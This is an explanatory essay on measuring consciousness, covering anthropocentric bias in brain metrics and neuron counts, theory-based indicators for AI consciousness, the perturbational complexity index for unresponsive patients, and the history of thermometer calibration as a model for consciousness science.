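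The formula for synergy doesn't favor a human value, so the models could have been organized quite differently from us, and their resemblance to us is a real finding. A score that peaks at a human value, by contrast, guarantees that only humanlike systems do well. The researchers still looked for this pattern of organization because others had found it in people, and they may have missed forms of organization that our brains lack.

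Some researchers present synergy as a mark of intelligence, not of consciousness. Humans have more synergy than other primates do, but that would be a poor reason to use it as a scale of consciousness.

### Changing the rules when another species wins

Researchers have long searched for a measure that explains human intelligence, but other species have repeatedly scored higher than humans on the measures considered. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) lists several such measures, including the mass of the brain, the mass of the cerebral cortex and how folded the cortex is. Humans rank first for the cortex's share of the whole brain, but only narrowly.

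A measure more favorable to humans is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Humans score between 7 and 8, whales and dolphins around 3, and African elephants 1.3. According to Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, researchers considered this the best guide to cognitive ability because it singles out humans. That comes close to choosing a measure for the result it gives. The quotient also works badly for other species. It ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, which behave more flexibly, and puts elephants at about the same level as camels and squirrels.

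Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead, and at first she counted those in the cortex and the cerebellum together. Then she and her colleagues counted the neurons of an elephant. It had 257 billion, three times as many as a human, but almost all of them were in the cerebellum. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, whereas the elephant's has 5.6 billion. The team concluded that superior cognitive abilities correlate with the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

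Changing a criterion after an unwelcome result needs a reason that doesn't depend on which species ranks highest. There is such a reason to exclude cerebellar neurons from a measure of consciousness, because people who lack most of their cerebellum remain conscious. Doctors would know this without any count of elephant neurons. The case is weaker for intelligence, because the human cerebellum also contributes to thinking. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the elephant's extra neurons mainly control its trunk, which would be a good reason to exclude them if true.

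A revised criterion should also be tested on species that weren't used to revise it. Whales seemed to be a difficult test. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. This was almost twice as many as in humans. They concluded that the number of these neurons couldn't explain why humans are cognitively superior. Someone determined to rank humans first could switch to neuron density, which is lower in pilot whales than in humans.

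But the whale figures may be too high. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex. A 2007 count, using methods like those of Mortensen and colleagues, had given 12.8 billion.

| Species | Whole brain (billions of neurons) | Cortex (billions of neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
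| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale, newer method | 57 | 3.2 |
| Minke whale, older method | not counted | 12.8 |
| Pilot whale, older method | not counted | 37.2 |

With the older method, researchers count cells in small samples of sliced tissue and scale up the result. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons in the neocortex of each whale. The estimate is often reliable, but it can be far off if the samples aren't typical. With the newer method, researchers break up the tissue until only the cells' nuclei are left floating in liquid, mix the liquid thoroughly, and count the nuclei in a few drops. Mixing prevents errors caused by neurons being packed more tightly in some places than in others.

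The older figure for the minke whale is four times the newer one. If the pilot whale's figure is too high by the same factor, the pilot whale has about 9.3 billion neurons, well below the human average. Herculano-Houzel and others had predicted only about 3 billion. These figures make it doubtful that any whale has more neurons in its cortex than we do, but they don't settle the question, since Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted a single minke whale and no pilot whales. Herculano-Houzel, who was one of the researchers, had also helped to invent the newer method and proposed the hypothesis that the older whale figures challenged. That is no reason to reject the result, but a pilot whale count by someone with less at stake would be useful.

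All these researchers were trying to explain intelligence, and connecting the number of neurons with consciousness would take a further argument. Counts in humans suggest that the number can't simply be an amount of consciousness. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Individuals varied by a factor of about two or more within each study, but nobody concludes that some people are twice as conscious as others.

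### Applying theories of human consciousness to machines

We might use a theory of consciousness to decide which human features matter. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used several scientific theories to draw up a list of indicators of consciousness for AI systems, such as having a global workspace or monitoring the reliability of one's own perceptions. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

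Colin Klein, who worked on a later version of the list, explains in a co-authored SciTechDaily article that the useful indicators all concern how a system processes information, so a chatbot can't satisfy them just by sounding human. Some indicators, such as the need to balance competing goals, are shared by many theories. Others, such as feedback, are required by only one theory but count as evidence under other theories.

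Checking an AI system for indicators drawn from theories of consciousness is a large improvement on asking a chatbot whether it is conscious. But the theories come from experiments on humans, so the indicators are ways a machine might resemble us. The article states flatly that no existing AI system is conscious. A lack of indicators can support that conclusion only as far as we trust the theories to cover every kind of consciousness, including kinds that don't occur in people.

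It can also be unclear what satisfies an indicator. According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires the brain to send information from later stages of perception back to earlier ones. As Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* points out, standard language models pass information in only one direction while producing each word, though they then read that word back, which might count as feedback in a loose sense. A definition that accepted any loop would include a thermostat connected to a heater, while one that accepted only the loops in a mammal's visual cortex would exclude octopuses as well as all computers.

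A theory of consciousness based on humans can describe our minds in more or less detail. With too much detail, it excludes every creature that isn't built like us, and with too little, it includes very simple devices. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. We can't find the right level of detail by experimenting on humans, because humans fit both the detailed description and the loose one. Shevlin recommends giving theories only a modest role and combining them with evidence about which abilities consciousness seems to support. This still leaves a lot to judgment, but it avoids treating every detail of the human brain as a requirement for consciousness.

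Kristin Andrews, another philosopher, proposes that scientists should start by assuming that all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness works, instead of first making each species pass a test. This would encourage research on simple animals such as worms, in which it might be easier to find out what consciousness depends on than in the human brain. It would also remove the advantage that such tests give to species resembling humans.

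If we assume every animal is conscious, we can't discover which animals aren't. The assumption may lead to good research, but a successful study of how a worm avoids harm wouldn't show that the worm feels anything. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which scientists launched in 2024, is more cautious. SciTechDaily reports that the declaration's more than 500 signatories consider consciousness a realistic possibility in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects.

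### When starting from humans becomes a bias

There are good reasons to start from humans. Each of us knows for certain that we ourselves are conscious, and other people resemble us so closely that hardly anyone doubts they are conscious too. Similar causes usually have similar effects, so resemblance to humans is evidence of consciousness. A mouse has nerves much like those that carry pain signals in humans, and it guards an injured paw as we might guard an injured hand. It would be unreasonable to ignore these similarities in order to be fair to creatures that lack them.

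Resemblance to humans is weaker evidence of consciousness when something else could explain it. A chatbot may complain of pain just as a person would, but its training on human writing would explain the complaint whether or not it felt anything. We have no similar reason to expect a mouse to imitate us.

People also make the opposite mistake of seeing minds where there are none. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* recalls that in 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that its chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Few people took this seriously at the time. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that we evolved to see minds too readily because overlooking another creature's intentions was more dangerous than imagining some that weren't there. We may spend resources that people and animals need on machines that aren't conscious, or let conscious machines suffer because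 we don't recognize that they are conscious. Giving up human standards wouldn't free us from human bias, because we would then have to rely on intuitions that are just as human.

A human feature can be a fair sign of consciousness without being a fair requirement for it. Suppose that one in a hundred kinds of conscious creature can talk, and no unconscious creature can. A creature that talks must then be conscious, but we learn very little from a creature's silence, which is 99 percent likely if it is conscious and certain if it isn't. If we had given the creature a 50 percent chance of being conscious, its silence should lower that only to about 49.7 percent. Treating silence as proof that it isn't conscious would be an anthropocentric mistake.

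A scale can also be checked against cases where people already expect a particular answer. Chandaria and his co-authors checked the method in *From cacophony to hierarchy* on a human and a thermostat, and it gave a high probability of consciousness for the human and a low one for the thermostat. Expecting a method to get these cases right isn't biased, but many different methods would pass both checks and still disagree about a bee. For current language models, this method gives probabilities from less than 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on the assumptions used.

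A high score for humans does not by itself make a scale suspect, and the scale may even be right to rank humans first. A scale is suspect if nothing could score higher than humans, as with a formula that peaks at the human value, or if researchers would have replaced it had something else come first. They can guard against the second problem by choosing the criterion before they collect data such as neuron counts. They may also be able to start with a scale based on humans and correct it in stages, as physicists did with temperature.

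For some purposes, researchers can avoid using a human value by comparing an animal with itself. If a measure falls whenever an octopus is under anesthetic and rises when it recovers, researchers could use it to help judge when the octopus is more likely to be conscious, without knowing what the same number would mean in a person. But they couldn't use it to judge whether an alert octopus is more or less conscious than an alert human.

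## A brain index that works without a settled theory

Some people who survive a severe brain injury open their eyes during the day but never respond to anyone. Doctors call this a vegetative state. Others are minimally conscious, which means they show small but definite signs of awareness, such as following a moving mirror with their eyes. Doctors tell the two states apart mainly by watching for movements, which a conscious patient may be unable to make. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) tests the brain directly, without requiring the patient to do anything or researchers to agree on what consciousness is.

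### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The index comes from *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali and colleagues, 2013). Integrated information theory inspired it, but calculating it doesn't involve Φ.

A researcher holds a coil against the patient's head and sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull to activate neurons in a small patch of cortex. About sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. A single response is noisy, so the researcher repeats the pulse 150 times or more and averages the recordings.

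Researchers then estimate where in the cortex the signals came from and enter the results in a grid. Each row is a place in the cortex, and each column is a moment. A cell contains a 1 if the pulse caused statistically significant activity at that place and moment, and a 0 if it didn't.

A computer then compresses the grid, much as it would compress a file. Two short strings, each with eight 0s and eight 1s, show how this works:

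0101010101010101

0110100010110101

The method divides a string into pieces, each of which is the shortest run of digits that hasn't appeared earlier:

0 · 1 · 01010101010101

0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 10101

In the first string, everything after the second digit repeats what came two places before, so it forms a single piece, and the whole string has three. The second string keeps producing new runs and has six pieces. A million digits in the first string's pattern would still have three pieces, whereas a million random digits would have about 50,000.

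The number of pieces also depends on the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s in it. To correct for this, researchers divide it by roughly the number they would expect in a random grid of the same size with the same proportion of 1s. If the grid has *L* cells, a proportion *p* of them are 1s, and it divides into *c* pieces, then

*PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)*

where *H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*. The value of *H* is 1 when half the cells are 1s, and about 0.47 when a tenth of them are. A large random grid has a PCI of about 1, and a grid with a very simple pattern has a PCI close to 0.

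Casali and colleagues illustrate the index with three recordings from one volunteer.

| State | Strength of pulse (volts per meter) | Response | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 90 | Widespread and varied | 0.51 |
| Deep sleep | 90 | Brief and local | 0.21 |
| Deep sleep | 160 | Widespread and uniform | 0.23 |

The weaker pulse during sleep affected only a small area, so most rows of the grid contained only 0s and were easy to compress. The stronger pulse affected much of the cortex, but the areas switched on together and stayed on, so many rows were nearly the same. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse reached many areas that responded at different times, so this grid was the hardest to compress.

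Random noise is hard to compress too, so a measure of the brain's spontaneous activity could count noise as complexity. Averaging the responses to many pulses removes most of the activity that the pulses didn't cause. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* gives another reason to use a pulse. Similar patterns of activity can occur in conscious and unconscious brains, but a pulse can reveal differences in how the brain's parts affect one another.

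### Setting and testing a cut-off

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under general anesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
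| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The healthy people's waking scores didn't overlap with their scores in deep sleep or under anesthesia. Three different anesthetics produced similarly low scores, and stimulating different parts of a healthy cortex didn't change the scores significantly.

People who were conscious but looked unconscious or could barely move also scored in the conscious range. One sleeper scored 0.46 shortly before waking and reporting a dream. The patients with locked-in syndrome, who could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, scored as high as healthy people. PCI therefore doesn't simply measure how responsive someone is.

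These groups were small, and the researchers found the gap between them only after seeing the scores. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set a cut-off using one group and then tested it on another. The first group was 150 people who could say, either at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, including people with brain injuries who could communicate. Others were dreaming, or had received the anesthetic ketamine and later described experiences they had while unresponsive. The rest were in deep sleep or under other anesthetics, and reported no experiences afterward.

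The researchers looked for the PCI score that best separated people who reported an experience from people who didn't. A cut-off of 0.31 classified everyone correctly, but they had chosen it to fit those same people. A stronger test used 38 minimally conscious patients whose data hadn't helped set the cut-off. PCI was above it in 36 of them, or 94.7 percent.

The researchers also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state. Nine scored above the cut-off, 21 had low scores, and 13 showed no significant response to the pulse.

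A team in Moscow repeated the test with the same cut-off, and the people who analyzed the recordings didn't know the patients' diagnoses. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports high scores in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones. In the two studies combined, 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients (94 percent) and 13 of 54 vegetative patients (24 percent) had high scores.

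Those 13 patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or their scores may be false alarms. Demertzi, Sitt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring states of pathological (un)consciousness*, favor the first explanation for the nine patients in the 2016 study, because nobody in the group of 150 scored above the cut-off while unconscious. But the brain-injured people in that group could all communicate, so the group can't show how often an injured brain gives a high score without consciousness.

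Later recovery would be some evidence that a patient had been conscious. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four high-scoring vegetative patients. One had become minimally conscious, and two hadn't improved. They had no outcomes for low-scoring patients, so we can't tell whether high scorers were more likely to recover.

### Use in hospitals

PCI is still mainly a research tool. In Moscow, a session took up to three hours, and the researchers needed a brain scan to aim the pulse. The original analysis is also slow and complicated. A newer version, PCI-ST, uses a simpler set-up and takes less than a second to compute. According to EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, it is as accurate as the original. Guidelines for diagnosing these patients mention PCI, but Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that a strong recommendation would require more evidence.

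Some of that evidence concerns patients whom an ordinary recording of electrical brain activity (EEG) would misclassify. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues studied minimally conscious patients, some of whose EEGs were full of the slow waves typical of deep sleep. PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in all the patients.

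Most research has involved patients weeks or months after their injury, but families often have to make decisions much earlier, in intensive care. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (2026) describes a critically ill patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state on several kinds of test, but whose response to magnetic pulses suggested they might be conscious. This single case shows that the method can be used in intensive care, but not how accurate it is there.

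A larger trial at Massachusetts General Hospital should help to answer that. The hospital plans to enroll 120 patients and check whether their responses to the pulse predict how they are doing six months later. Its *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness* explains that a patient's level of consciousness is a major factor in families' decisions about withdrawing life support, and that doctors still can't assess it reliably in intensive care.

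*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* proposes measuring the complexity of spontaneous brain activity rather than the response to a pulse. This would be much easier at the bedside, if it turns out to distinguish complexity from noise as well as the pulse method does.

### Classifying people and measuring an amount

A blood test for pregnancy measures the concentration of a hormone. Above a certain concentration, the woman is very probably pregnant, but doubling the concentration doesn't double the degree of pregnancy. The number is useful because it helps answer a yes-or-no question.

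The evidence for PCI mostly supports using it in the same way. The 150 people told researchers whether they had experienced anything, not how conscious they had been. Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered* describes what such an index has to determine as "a single bit of information". Demertzi and colleagues accept that such reports provide only a very coarse calibration.

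We therefore can't conclude that someone with a score of 0.6 is twice as conscious as someone with a score of 0.3. A score of 0.3 is below the cut-off, and healthy people with scores that low were in deep sleep or under anesthesia. If they had no experience at all, nobody can be twice as conscious as they were. PCI does have a zero, but people seem to lose consciousness at scores well above it.

Subtracting the cut-off from every score wouldn't fix this, because the ratios between scores would depend on which cut-off we used, and any cut-off from 0.31 up to 0.44 would have separated the healthy people in the 2013 study equally well. If we subtracted 0.31, two people who scored 0.6 and 0.45 would have 0.29 and 0.14, so the first would seem about twice as conscious as the second. If we subtracted 0.4, they would have 0.2 and 0.05, and the first would seem four times as conscious. The cut-off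 was chosen to classify people, and it can do that without marking the exact point where consciousness begins.

The newer version of the index, PCI-ST, raises a similar problem. Its formula differs from PCI's, so the ratio between two people's scores can depend on which version is used. Both versions classify people equally well, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which ratio is right, if either is.

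### The case for reading PCI as a level

PCI might still put people in the right order, even if the ratios between scores mean nothing. Casali and colleagues call it an index of the level of consciousness, and they have some evidence that it does more than separate the conscious from the unconscious. They tested six people awake, under light sedation with propofol and under deep anesthesia. When lightly sedated, the six responded only to a loud or repeated call of their name, or to a mild prod. They scored between 0.34 and 0.42 in that state, lower than when awake and higher than under deep anesthesia. Another person scored 0.39 while falling asleep, and minimally conscious patients scored, on average, between vegetative and locked-in patients.

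We would expect this if consciousness faded gradually and PCI fell with it. A simple detector could also give intermediate readings, but it would be a surprising coincidence if it kept giving them for people who seemed partly conscious for such different reasons.

These people may instead have been conscious only part of the time. Researchers calculate PCI from the average response to 200 pulses, which take about seven minutes at one pulse every two seconds or so. Someone who was fully conscious for half of the session and unconscious for the other half might get an intermediate score without being half conscious at any point. PCI could also reflect how well the cortex is working, which may affect attention and memory without changing how conscious someone is.

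Bayne, Hohwy and Owen doubt that we can rank a vivid dream against light sedation. PCI does rank them, at least in this small sample, where the dreamer's 0.46 is higher than the scores of all six sedated people. PCI could settle the ranking even if comparing the two experiences can't, but only if we already had reason to think that it measures how conscious people are, and the yes-or-no reports don't provide one.

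The index also doesn't reflect some differences that doctors might call differences in level. Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with more complex behavior, such as following commands, and those with simpler behavior. The 2016 study hadn't found one either. PCI could still measure level, because a patient can be highly conscious and unable to follow a command. But this makes the idea harder to test, because a supporter can count agreement with behavior as evidence for the index and attribute disagreement to the limitations of behavior as a measure.

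Demertzi and colleagues, who include Simone Sarasso, one of the developers of PCI, are careful about what they claim. They want to find out which global state a patient is in and, citing Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, say they aren't necessarily trying to rank patients by how conscious they are. Knowing a patient's global state is also more useful for most bedside decisions.

PCI also requires much less theory. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory can use it without accepting integrated information theory, since they too expect a conscious brain to share information widely. Refuting integrated information theory would not change the finding that 36 patients scored above the cut-off. Because PCI's success fits both theories, it is only weak evidence for integrated information theory, which inspired it. Casali and colleagues conclude only that consciousness is linked to complexity.

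### What a low score means

A low score can have causes other than unconsciousness. The pulse may have hit damaged tissue, which doesn't respond normally even when the rest of the brain is working. Researchers therefore try to stimulate several places and, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* explains, usually keep the highest score. But half of the 24 patients in Moscow could be stimulated in only one place, because of the position of their injuries or because they became tired, and Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that some scores may be too low.

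Testing a single place in the brain can mislead, because part of the cortex can evidently behave as if it were asleep while the person is awake. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers stimulated the cortex near the injury in awake stroke patients. The cortex responded with a large, simple wave like the one that occurs in deep sleep, but this abnormality was limited to the injured area or areas connected to it.

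Even when researchers stimulate healthy tissue, a low score is weaker evidence against consciousness the more conscious patients the test misses. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients diagnosed as vegetative are actually conscious, and that no unconscious patient gets a high score. If PCI detects 94 percent of the conscious patients, it misses 12. Then 812 patients get low scores, and about 1.5 percent of them are conscious. A low score would therefore be strong evidence against consciousness in any one patient, but in a hospital with many low-scoring patients, a few would probably still be conscious.

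But the 94 percent figure comes from minimally conscious patients, who can show some signs of awareness. Patients who are conscious but show no signs may have different injuries, and nobody knows how many of them PCI detects. If PCI detected only half of them, 900 patients would get low scores and 100 of those, or 11 percent, would be conscious. A low score should therefore make doctors less confident that a patient is conscious, but they can't safely treat it as proof that the patient isn't.

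We could conclude even less from a low score in an octopus or a computer chip, because researchers set the cut-off of 0.31 using data from people who could say whether they had been conscious.

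## What the history of temperature shows

Temperature measurement also began with what people could report. In 1600 people could tell how warm a room was only by feeling it. By 1850 they had thermometers that worked in places too hot or cold to touch, and they trusted these over their own skin. They made most of this progress before they knew what temperature was. Some philosophers and scientists, often drawing on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), hope to measure consciousness the same way. They would start from what people say about their experience and improve the measures before anyone has the right theory.

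### From touch to fixed points

Touch is a fairly good guide to which of two things is warmer, but it sometimes gives contradictory results. If someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Michel points out in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that people could detect this error without a thermometer, just by assuming that the same water can't be hot and cold at once.

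The first instruments, called thermoscopes, were glass tubes in which air or liquid expanded as it got warmer. They had no numbers, so they could show which of two baths was warmer but not by how much. People trusted them because they agreed with touch in ordinary cases. They also gave a single reading for the lukewarm water, which gave people a reason to trust them over touch when the two disagreed.

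To put numbers on a thermoscope, people needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included the melting of butter. A thermoscope could test them, since its liquid only had to return to the same mark each time. Even boiling water was less reliable than it seemed. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* retells Chang's account of a committee that the Royal Society appointed in 1776, when the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their boiling points for water. Differences in air pressure explained only part of this. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.

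Scientists dealt with this by specifying the conditions. They held the thermometer in the steam instead of the water and corrected for air pressure. Ordinary water also worked better than very pure water, because air and dust help it boil normally. Chang concludes that if nature doesn't supply good fixed points, people have to manufacture them.

### How to check a thermometer without a thermometer

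Two fixed points aren't enough for a scale. Suppose that the mercury in a tube stands at height *h₀* in melting ice and *h₁₀₀* in steam. The obvious rule is to divide the distance between these marks into a hundred equal steps, so that the temperature at height *h* is

*T = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀)*

Marking evenly spaced degrees on a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Alcohol and water thermometers marked the same way give different readings. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, when the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to compare each liquid's height with the true temperature, but to measure that we would need a thermometer we already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

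De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C, which he thought must produce water at 50°C. Mercury thermometers came closest to reading 50°C. But the mixture is at exactly 50°C only if warming water from 10°C to 11°C takes as much heat as warming it from 90°C to 91°C, and nobody could check that without already having an accurate thermometer.

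In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest goal. He tested which types of thermometer were consistent, without trying to show which type was correct. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and air thermometers filled to different densities. At high temperatures the mercury thermometers differed by more than 5°C, while the air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. Because an object can't have two temperatures at once, the disagreement counted heavily against using mercury as the standard.

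Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove that any type was right, because all the air thermometers might have been wrong by the same amount. According to the NYU notes, Regnault compared them only up to about 340°C and didn't establish that air expands evenly.

Scientists extended the scale by similar steps. Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury keeps shrinking regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured the same point with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of two metals, which all gave about −40°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much clay shrinks when heated, but other methods gave much lower temperatures. Chang judged that each of the rival methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed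 with one another.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

Meaningful ratios between temperatures came late, and they came from theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based his scale on an imaginary perfect engine, which takes in heat from something hot, turns some of it into work and releases the rest into something cold. On the final version of the scale, the ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released:

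*T(hot) / T(cold) = Q(in) / Q(out)*

A perfect engine running between steam and melting ice would release 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in, so steam is about 1.37 times as hot as ice. Since nobody can build a perfect engine, Thomson and James Joule used experiments on real gases to connect this definition of temperature with actual thermometers.

### Calibrating reports of experience

Consciousness researchers face a circular problem like Regnault's. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that if people's reports are the only way to study experience, nobody can tell when the reports are wrong. Michel replies that one measure can help check another even if neither is accurate, as touch helped check thermoscopes.

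In a typical experiment, a picture appears very briefly and the participant says whether it was there. Researchers then calculate *d′* ("d-prime"), which represents how well the person can tell a picture from a blank screen:

*d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose Ann says "yes" on 84 percent of trials with a picture and 16 percent of those without. Her *d′* is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Ben is more cautious and says "yes" on 50 percent and 2 percent, so his *d′* is about 0 − (−2) = 2. Ben reports fewer pictures, but he can tell them from blank screens as well as Ann can.

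Michel suggests two rough principles. The first is that the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. This makes *d′* a reasonable guide when, for example, a large picture of a squirrel stays on the screen for three seconds. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The two principles conflict in blindsight, where patients do better than chance at identifying things they say they can't see. Michel takes the second principle as a reason to distrust *d′* in that case. If a measure based on reports matches *d′* in ordinary cases and also gives the right answer about blindsight, it is better than *d′* alone, much as the thermoscope was better than touch. But researchers disagree about the right answer, because some think these patients have faint experiences and are too cautious to report them.

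Researchers can also predict how people would behave if something were distorting a measure, then check whether they behave that way. In some experiments, participants bet on their answers instead of rating their confidence, because someone who saw a word clearly should bet more. But people may bet too little because they dislike losing money. In 2010, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan let people bet either £5 or 50p that they had correctly told a word from a string of letters. They calculated how people would bet if they cared equally about gains and losses, and how they would bet if they especially disliked losses. The participants' bets matched the second prediction, so other researchers designed versions in which nobody could lose money.

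These methods mainly help to answer a yes-or-no question. Michel prefers to speak of "detecting" consciousness, because "measuring" it assumes that it is a quantity. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, he raises a related problem about the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate how clearly they saw something. He argues that the ratings are ambiguous unless researchers first establish what the scale measures. For example, a middle rating could mean that someone was partly conscious of a shape, or fully conscious of part of it.

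### Working outward from clear cases

Bayne and colleagues propose a way to study consciousness beyond people who can report their experiences. They suppose that consciousness is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is organized and not just what people find convenient. Gold is a natural kind, and its color and softness occur together because of the kind of atom it is made of. If consciousness is also a natural kind, the abilities and brain activity associated with it should occur together.

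Researchers would first run many tests for consciousness on healthy adults and keep those that agree. They would then run those tests, along with some new ones, on a neighboring group, such as unresponsive patients. If one test kept disagreeing with the others there, they would trust it less, even for healthy adults. They would then use the revised set on groups less like us.

It isn't obvious which groups are closest to us. Newborn babies are more closely related to us than octopuses are, but adult octopuses might be closer to us in some cognitive abilities. Brown, Paul and Birch favor starting with animals in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they aren't sure how much they disagree with Brown, Paul and Birch.

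*Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) describes how the method might apply to fish. When people consciously see something, they can override the response it would otherwise trigger, and they quickly notice when a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish could do both, but lost both abilities when a second image followed the first so closely that a person would not consciously see the first, that would be good evidence that fish process what they see in the way that accompanies experience in humans.

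Researchers could use the same method to correct people's reports about themselves. When people who report having mental images imagine something, their pupils change size, and frightening stories cause a stronger fear response in them than in people who report no images. If someone claimed to have vivid images but showed neither effect, researchers would have reason to doubt the claim, just as we doubt our sense of touch when a thermometer gives a different result.

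Tests will sometimes disagree about the same patient, and Bayne and colleagues suggest weighing them by how often each one is wrong. Suppose that one in five unresponsive patients is conscious. A command-following test detects 25 percent of the conscious patients and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of the others. Another test, of whether a patient's brain follows the story of a film, detects 50 percent and gives a false alarm for 2 percent. If a patient passes the first and fails the second, and the tests' errors are independent, the odds that the patient is conscious are

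*(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.25 / 0.01) × (0.5 / 0.98) ≈ 3.2*

which is a probability of about 76 percent. But if the first test gave false alarms for 10 percent of unconscious patients, the probability would be only 24 percent. Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate for people who later say whether they were conscious. For an octopus, they would have to guess.

### Where the comparison fails

Gamez takes normal adult brains as his standard. He accepts that when scientists apply a theory of consciousness to bats, robots or people with brain damage, nobody can verify the results, which he calls deductions. He still expects that we could reasonably believe them if the theory had proved reliable in normal adults.

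Thermometers also measured temperatures that no one could check by touch. Pouillet's instruments depended on different physical processes, so it would have been a strange coincidence for them all to be wrong by the same amount. But researchers choose tests for consciousness that match what humans report, so the tests share a source of error. Suppose three tests all respond to the ability to hold information in memory for a few seconds. They would agree about both humans and octopuses, whether or not an octopus's experience has anything to do with memory.

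In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik concede that some anthropocentrism seems inevitable in this approach. They add that researchers need both a set of tests that agree and a reason to think that the differences between humans and another species don't matter. *Where's My Consciousness-Ometer?* (2022) recommends drawing on brain activity, behavior and creative products. Using varied measures helps only if they don't all go wrong for the same reason.

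Although Michel defends calibration in humans, he is skeptical of some inferences from humans to animals. In one paper, he challenges the argument that animals are conscious if they are capable of trace conditioning, a kind of learning that seems to require consciousness in people. A tone that someone consciously hears usually also produces a stronger signal in the brain, and the stronger signal may be what makes the learning possible. Schwitzgebel praises the paper in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* but disagrees with Michel about how to treat signal strength. If being conscious of a tone partly consists in having a strong signal, researchers who remove differences in strength would also remove what they want to study.

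We also have no agreed way to decide when a surprising result should change our minds. Negro and Mudrik discuss the worm *C. elegans*, which passes a test of whether an animal will put up with something harmful to get a reward. Irvine concludes that the test is invalid, because the worm is too simple to be conscious. Someone else could conclude that the worm is conscious. People knew that touch had failed as a measure of temperature when it implied that the same water was both hot and cold, which is a contradiction. A conscious worm is not a contradiction, so we can't tell in the same way whether this test has failed.

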